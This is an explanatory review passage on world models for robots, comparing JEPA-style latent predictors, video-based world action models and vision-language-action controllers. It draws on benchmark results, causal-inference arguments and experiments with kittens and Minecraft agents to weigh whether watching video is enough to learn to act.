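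V-JEPA 2-AC plans by trying out movements in the model, with a picture as its goal. Assran and colleagues tested it in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with objects that were new to the model. They compared it with Octo, which goes directly from pictures to movements, and in one lab with a version of Cosmos that they had adapted to take actions. These are the success rates in that lab, out of ten attempts:

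| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Planning time for each action | 16 seconds | no planning | 4 minutes |

V-JEPA 2-AC also tried ten times as many possible movements as Cosmos in each round of planning, so it evaluated each one about 150 times as fast. A robot planning with Cosmos would need more than an hour to move one cup. This difference in speed is the best evidence for the practical side of LeCun's argument, that a planner shouldn't have to generate a video of every option. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Cosmos had 7 billion parameters and nobody had reported using it to control a robot before. A smaller or faster generator might have done better.

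The robot also had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. As the model looks further ahead, its prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially, so they left planning without the intermediate pictures to later work.

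### Larger JEPAs

In October 2026 a team at Meta reported what happens when such a model grows. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept an updated V-JEPA encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They used 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error fell along the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the computing used in training and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger ones closely. So P2, the premise that prediction at scale works for any modality, has support for latent representations too.

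In simulation, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training compute increased. Models learned to move the arm to a position at about 10²⁰ training operations, to reach around an obstacle at about 10²¹, and to push an object toward a target at about 10²². No model trained with less compute than that succeeded at pushing.

A real robot arm then received a single picture of the goal and no intermediate ones. The largest model grasped objects in 67 percent of attempts, lifted them in 50 percent, and picked them up and placed them in 27 percent. V-JEPA 2-AC scored higher on the last task, but it had intermediate pictures, which made the task easier. π0.5, a model from Levine's company that follows written instructions, succeeded at picking and placing in 53 percent of attempts but at grasping in only 5 percent. Zholus and colleagues suspect that words like "lift" are rare in its training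 recordings.

They also found that their models were close to saturation. According to the curve fitted for the real arm, unlimited computing would remove only a few percent of the largest model's error. Some of the remaining error must come from randomness, and a network that makes a single prediction can't avoid it. But some came from the training method, because the error that would remain with unlimited computing fell when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

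### AMI Labs and hierarchical prediction

LeCun's Paris-based company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors included NVIDIA and Samsung. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) lists RoboJEPA as the company's work, but the RoboJEPA paper credits Meta. A clearer example of AMI's research is a system in which several JEPAs work at different time scales.

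*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes LeCun, stacks up to four of these networks. Each has its own representation and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below it. The top level makes a rough plan, and its predictions become goals for the level below, and so on down to the level that moves the robot. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk through a maze. A single JEPA succeeded 18 percent of the time, two levels 39 percent and three levels 73 percent, with less computing for planning. A fourth level lowered the rate to 63 percent.

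In the experiment, the encoder also dropped detail much as LeCun said it would. The position of the ant's legs, which changes quickly and is hard to predict far ahead, became harder to recover from the representations at each higher level. The ant's place in the maze remained easy to recover. In another test, an irrelevant object moved smoothly but sometimes jumped to a random place, and the higher levels gradually lost information about its position.

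However, the network dropped the object because it was hard to predict, not because it was irrelevant. If the object had been a child running across the robot's path, a planner would have needed that information. The lower levels still record such things, which may be enough for a quick reaction but not for planning a route around them. The effect also hardly appeared when the task was to push or lift objects, because everything in those scenes moves at similar speeds.

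Other recent work focuses on speed and precise control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained one network both to predict representations and to propose actions, so that the planner compares only sensible options. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the success rate rose from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on long tasks, and planning was 32 times as fast.

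These are large gains on narrow tasks. French Tech Journal also reports JEPA papers on finance and self-driving cars, but each applies the method to a new field with a new model. No single JEPA comes close to a language model's range, which runs from translation to mathematical proofs, and V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after its developers connected it to a language model. In his keynote, LeCun pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher almost without practice, and that no AI can. This is true of JEPAs too. The gap between JEPAs and language models may partly reflect a late start, since language models had years of heavy investment before they became so general. For now, though, the case for JEPAs as a path to general intelligence rests more on the argument than on results.

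### The case for staying close to observations

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, object to the method itself. According to *Business World Model* (2026), they worry that a latent representation that isn't firmly tied to observations is hard to check and unreliable for long plans. *PAN* (2025), the paper on their group's competing system, argues that training only on representations risks collapse, that the methods for preventing collapse are fragile, and that nothing stops the encoder from discarding information that turns out to matter.

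The paper also cites a theorem by Xing and colleagues, which says that a model that predicts the observation well must also predict its representation well, but that the reverse doesn't always hold. Running the encoder on a correct prediction of the observation gives the correct representation. But an encoder might give a full glass and an empty glass the same representation. A network could then predict that representation perfectly and still be unable to predict whether a push would spill water.

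PAN therefore predicts a latent state, as a JEPA does, but a diffusion model then turns that state into video. Training compares the video with what really happened, so if the state leaves out the water, the video will be wrong and the error will show up.

The theorem doesn't refute LeCun, since it starts from a model that predicts the observation well, and his point is that no model can do this for grass or droplets. But it does identify what his method gives up. A JEPA can have a low loss either because it predicts well or because its encoder has made the task easy, and researchers can't tell which from the loss alone, so they need other checks. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into pictures that people could inspect, and they ran the model on a robot. Both checks compare the model with the world, but only after training, too late to correct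 what the encoder has dropped.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the choice as a trade-off in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. They find that a larger representation reduces the error from what it can't express but increases the error from having too little data to learn it. In their experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting the input when the observations were unpredictable or the planning was difficult. That supports LeCun's position for unpredictable scenes, but there is less reason to leave out detail when scenes are predictable and data is plentiful.

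### Explicit three-dimensional structure

Like LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs in 2024, thinks that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, but she proposes a different solution. LeCun lets the network find a useful representation, while World Labs builds in the fact that space has three dimensions. Li calls her goal "spatial intelligence" and describes it as the next frontier of AI, according to *From language models to world models*, an overview by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

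World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced the company's latest model in September. The model was trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional data. It generates pictures, so it is the kind of model that LeCun advises against. Atlas can turn up to a few dozen photographs of a place into new views and an explicit three-dimensional reconstruction. It can also generate up to a minute of video in which the user controls the camera exactly.

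A lasting three-dimensional record would help with some failures of ordinary video models, such as counting the same chairs twice or losing the paint on a wall. It can also be checked against measurements of the real room, which addresses part of Xing's objection.

Geometry doesn't determine how things move, however. Even a perfect three-dimensional model of a glass on a table wouldn't show how slippery the table is. World Labs says its models should eventually help robots plan, but most of the abilities it lists for Atlas involve changing the viewpoint or reconstructing a scene, and none involves predicting what happens when something is pushed.

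## Whether watching is enough without acting

V-JEPA 2 could control a robot arm only after Meta's researchers added recordings of the arm's movements. Whether this counts against P6, the claim that watching is enough, depends on what those recordings supplied that a million hours of video lacked.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose someone trains a network on 1,000 short videos of a street. In 300 of them, people are carrying open umbrellas and the pavement is wet. In the other 700, nobody has an umbrella and the pavement is dry. The network can predict one from the other perfectly:

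P(wet | umbrellas) = 1

Now the mayor wants to know what would happen if everyone in the street opened an umbrella. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of a wet pavement in that case as P(wet | do(umbrellas)). The "do" means that someone opens the umbrellas whatever the weather, instead of waiting to see them. At least three explanations fit all 1,000 videos:

| Explanation | Chance of wet pavement when umbrellas are in view | Chance of wet pavement if everyone has to open one | Chance of umbrellas if someone wets the pavement |
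|---|---|---|---|
| Rain causes both | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Umbrellas make the pavement wet | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Wet pavement makes people open umbrellas | 100% | 30% | 100% |

If rain causes both, opening umbrellas doesn't change the weather, and the pavement will be wet only as often as it rains. The videos can't show which row is correct. It doesn't even help if the rain is visible. If rain is the only possible common cause, the way to allow for it is to average over the weather:

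P(wet | do(umbrellas)) = 0.3 · P(wet | umbrellas, rain) + 0.7 · P(wet | umbrellas, no rain)

The last probability has to come from videos with umbrellas and no rain, and there aren't any. A million more videos like the existing ones wouldn't help. But one video of open umbrellas over a dry pavement would rule out the second explanation, and one of a shopkeeper hosing down the pavement while nobody reaches for an umbrella would rule out the third.

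Pearl sorts questions into three levels: which things occur together, what happens if someone changes something, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that complete data on one level almost never determine all the answers on the next. Here "almost never" means that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

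This rules out any method that works out the effects of every possible action from observed frequencies alone, without assumptions about causes. Using a larger network doesn't change that. But some individual questions may still be answerable, and a learner can make assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects. The internet also contains much more than passive observations. Videos show people acting, like the shopkeeper with the hose, and text describes experiments and their results, so a viewer can learn from experiments that someone else did.

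Recordings of people's actions may not show the reasons for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on. It will match the recordings very well, but on the road it may never start braking, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

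### Sport on television, kittens and infants

Levine has a different objection to learning by watching. In the interview with Patel, he imagined someone who spends a year watching recordings of all kinds of sport and only then learns that the job is to play tennis. Someone who knew this from the start would watch differently. He pointed to psychology experiments in which people concentrating on a task fail to see things right in front of them. He therefore expects models that already control robots to learn more from other data, because they can pick out what is relevant to the task, though he doesn't think this solves everything.

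This is an argument about efficiency. The year of sport is wasteful but not useless, and a network can watch far more sport than any person. The evidence from Levine's own company is also mixed. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of robot controllers, describes tests in which the company removed different kinds of training data from its model π0.5. Data from other robots and places was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Captions and questions about pictures from the web helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and their effect on overall success wasn't statistically significant. Having a purpose did not make every kind of data useful, although the tests did not include ordinary web video.

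The best-known experiment on watching without acting used kittens. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens, raised mostly in the dark, into a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same thing. Afterward the kittens that had walked put out their paws when someone lowered them toward a surface, and they avoided the side of a glass sheet that appeared to have a deep drop under it. The kittens that had ridden in the basket did neither reliably.

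The result is weaker evidence about P6 than people often assume. The passengers behaved normally after about two days of moving around freely in the light, so they could quickly learn whatever they had lacked. The tests measured whether a kitten could use sight to guide its body, not whether it knew how objects behave. The passengers may also have learned something false, because they could move their legs without changing what they saw. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens who couldn't walk around still learned to avoid the drop if they had moving toy cars to watch. That suggests attention was part of what the passengers had lacked, which fits Levine's argument better than the claim that learning requires movement.

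LeCun replies that infants learn a great deal before they can manipulate anything. At a few months old, they can hardly hold a toy but already expect hidden objects to still exist. This is good evidence that watching can teach a learner what to expect. The evidence is weaker for gravity, because LeCun himself says infants don't expect unsupported objects to fall until about nine months, and by then most have dropped a lot of things. It also doesn't cover the effects of a learner's own actions, which a world model in LeCun's sense has to predict.

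### Learning Minecraft from recordings

An agent can learn from records of actions without acting itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The recordings included every key press and mouse movement, and labels showing when a player obtained certain items. The network first learned to predict what the screen would show after each action. It then practiced by trial and error inside its own predictions, and did not play the real game until it was tested.

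In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 percent of the time. A controller built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to copy the same players made the pickaxe in 11 percent of games. OpenAI's Video PreTraining agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, for which another network had guessed the key presses, but without practice in the game it rarely got further than sticks. So Dreamer 4 learned a very long task without acting, though not reliably. But it didn't learn by watching alone, because it had a complete record of what the players did.

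In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues measured how many of those action records the prediction part needs. They kept all the video but removed most of the action records, then compared the network's predictions with what really happened next. They used two measures, PSNR, which compares individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares patterns of light and dark. On their scale, a network trained with no action records scores 0 percent and one trained with all of them scores 100 percent.

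| Action labels | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only in the game's main world, tested in its two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

A hundred hours is 4 percent of the total, so most of what this network learned came from video without actions. The last row is perhaps more surprising. The network could mostly predict what actions would do in the two other worlds, even though they look very different and its training included them only as unlabeled video. The test has limits. It covered 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, and nobody trained a diamond-hunting agent with only 100 labeled hours. Minecraft also has a short list of possible key presses, and they work the same way everywhere.

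The prediction network also had to learn what a player's actions cause, not just what usually accompanies them. If its input included the fact that a player was looking for diamonds, it could predict diamonds just because such players often find them. The researchers therefore left the task out of its input. They also avoided training it on clips selected for success, which would have made its predictions too optimistic. Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator, shows what can go wrong. After a player placed a few blocks, it added large structures that the player had never built, possibly because people in the recordings who place a few blocks usually go on to build something. People completed 14 of 16 set tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulation and five inside the larger version of Oasis.

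Acting can also be enough without watching anyone. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version of Dreamer that learned Minecraft by playing, without any human recordings. Every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, though breaking blocks was simplified. At the game's normal speed of 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play. A program can fail for weeks in a game without doing much harm, but a robot learning to wash dishes by trial and error would break many dishes.

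### Two kinds of robot controller

Most general robot controllers start from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in pictures. Developers add a part that puts out movements and train the whole on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. They call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It predicts the next short series of movements from the camera picture and a written instruction:

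p(actions | picture, instruction)

A VLA learns about objects and words from the web, but it learns how things move mostly from the robot recordings. It doesn't have to predict what the camera will show next, although the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a general enough VLA would contain the information needed to do so anyway.

The alternative starts from a video generator. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) noted that video generators had so far been used mainly for entertainment, and proposed using them as planners, agents and simulators. Chen (2025) reached a similar position in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, after trying to improve the spatial reasoning of vision-language models, which often can't estimate distances. Chen concluded that language is a poor medium for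 describing movement.

By 2026 several groups had built such controllers, which they call world action models. The approach is easiest to see in DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, developed at NVIDIA. It predicts video and movements together, which amounts to two predictions:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) · p(actions | past, video)

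The first factor is a forecast of what the camera will show if the task goes well. The second is the movement that would get the robot from one picture to the next. Any video can help with the first, so in principle only the second needs recordings of a robot's actions. This suits the available data. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the company's Cosmos 3 model was trained on 348 million videos and 8 million action samples.

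Some developers try to delay the need for recorded actions. LAPA and UniVLA, which Kadam and Parsa describe, learn from video by creating a code for whatever changed between two frames and treating it as an action. They still need a small network, trained on data from a robot, to translate the codes into real movements.

### Results on real robots

Ye and colleagues started from a video generator with 14 billion parameters and trained it on about 500 hours of recordings from one type of two-armed robot. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings. They tested all three models in places and with objects that weren't in the data. They repeated the comparison on a one-armed robot, the Franka, with public recordings. The task progress score gives partial credit, for example for picking up the right object.

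| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, familiar tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% | near 0 |
| Two arms, new tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% | below 1% |
| Franka, new tasks, progress | 49% | 33% | not tested |
| Franka, new tasks, completed | 22.5% | 12.5% | not tested |

The new tasks for the two-armed robot included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some of their partial credit. When DreamZero failed, it was usually because it predicted the wrong video and the robot did what the video showed.

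These are the strongest results for video, since they come from real robots and the controllers shared their final training data. But they aren't a clean comparison of video with language. DreamZero is larger than most VLAs, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. On the Franka, each controller had 40 attempts at new tasks, so the success rates of 22.5 and 12.5 percent represent nine and five successes. After further training on single tasks, DreamZero clearly beat the VLAs only at packing fruit and roughly matched them at folding shirts and clearing tables.

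A comparison from Huawei had a more even result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, took finished controllers and changed the lighting, camera position, instructions and other conditions in two simulators. They emphasize how well the world action models held up. The size of each drop is more informative:

| Simulator | Controller | Normal conditions | Changed conditions | Drop in points |
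|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA (world action model) | 92.1% | 74.2% | 17.9 |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4% | 58.6% | 19.8 |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy (world action model) | 98.5% | 82.2% | 16.3 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 85.7% | 11.2 |

LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 was nearly as large before the changes as after them, so most of the lead doesn't come from greater robustness. World action models coped well with noise and clutter but badly with a new camera angle. π0.5 had learned from more varied robot data than Cosmos-Policy, which suggests that varied robot data can make up for a lack of video training. π0.5 was also at least 4.8 times as fast as any of the world action models.

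### Learning a new task from video without actions

The closest test of P6 is to show a controller a new task on video, without recording any movements, and see whether it can do the task. Ye and colleagues filmed nine tasks that were new to DreamZero, eight times each. After 12 minutes of video of people doing the tasks, DreamZero's average progress rose from 38.3 to 54.3 percent. After 20 minutes of video of another robot, it rose to 55.4 percent. Each of these averages has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so chance could explain some, or possibly all, of the gain.

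The effect was much larger in simulation. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a world action model on the movements from three of the four groups of tasks in LIBERO and tested it on the fourth. It succeeded 6.25 percent of the time without any data from the fourth group, and 69.9 percent of the time with video of those tasks but no movements.

The improvement depended on how the controller used its predictions. To save time, some developers train a network to predict video but skip the prediction when the robot acts. A controller built this way did just as well on familiar tasks, but the same videos raised its success on new tasks only from 2.1 to 5.9 percent. The controller that kept the prediction step didn't need to complete it, though. Running the video part once, on pure noise, gave nearly all the benefit of the full ten steps on the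 group of tasks where the researchers tried it. So LeCun seems to be right that a robot doesn't have to generate a video before it moves, even though this network learned its useful representations by being trained to generate video.

High LIBERO scores should be read with some caution. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, reached 91.7 percent without training a controller. Their program looked up the most similar moments in the recordings and repeated the movements. Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two VLAs' success rates fell from over 90 percent to zero when someone moved the objects slightly. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found that removing a few extra settings from the written instructions raised two models' success rates by up to 51.7 points, and that such changes can reverse which of two models scores higher.

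Copying recorded movements can't explain the result from Zhou and colleagues, since none were recorded for the new tasks. But the videos probably showed scenes very close to the ones in the test, so the network may only have had to follow a film nearly identical to one it had seen. It had also learned from the other three groups how the robot's movements change the picture. The experiment supports a limited version of P6, in which an agent that knows what its own movements do can learn a new task by watching.

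### Controllers that combine the two

The most capable systems increasingly use both approaches. One example is π0.7, a VLA that Levine's company introduced in April (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). A second model, built on an image generator with training on web video, draws how the scene should look a moment later, and π0.7 takes that picture as part of its instructions. π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. It could also operate an espresso machine without extra training on that task, about as well as much more specialized models that their developers had refined by trial and error.

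Its training data also included failed attempts, with labels for mistakes and for how well each attempt went. Videos of people doing things properly would lack this information. A network trained only on successful grasps is unlikely to learn which grasps slip, much as the network trained on the shortest taxi routes never learned to recover from a wrong turn.

Language models can also use a world model to check their plans. In *World Action Planner* (2026), GPT-5.4 directed a simulated robot that had to pick up groceries in new arrangements. When the robot carried out GPT-5.4's proposals directly, it scored an average of 38 percent over six tasks. When a world model first predicted the result of each proposal and the program searched for a better one, the average rose to 79 percent. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 38 to 82 percent. Neither language model had changed, so the lower scores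 came from lacking a way to predict what an action would do.

A world model that only chooses among proposed actions is limited by the quality of those proposals. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a VLA that proposed eight options at a time, from which a world model chose the best. Success rose from 65 to 77 percent on the main tasks and from 25 to 49 percent on variants with similar objects. With new kinds of objects or movements, success stayed near zero because none of the eight proposals was any good.

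These results only partly support the expectation that adding video to language models would produce general intelligence. Video seems to help with physical skill, as P3 would suggest, but the clearest gains came from video generators that learn by removing noise, with recorded actions added, rather than from a language model trained to predict the next piece of video. LeCun's side was right that actions matter, but its claim that predicting pictures is a dead end looks weaker, since DreamZero was built on a network that predicts pictures. According to The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, a report on a survey of the field, nobody has yet compared the designs under identical conditions, so which is better remains open.

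The same report notes that nearly all these models work from camera images alone, although delicate tasks also depend on touch and force. Martin Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to the Associated Press in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), which ABC News republished. He said that picking up a coffee mug involves its shape, the movement of the hand and the contact between them. A video shows the shape and movement fairly well but doesn't record how hard the fingers press, so a robot has to learn that from touch sensors or by trial and error.
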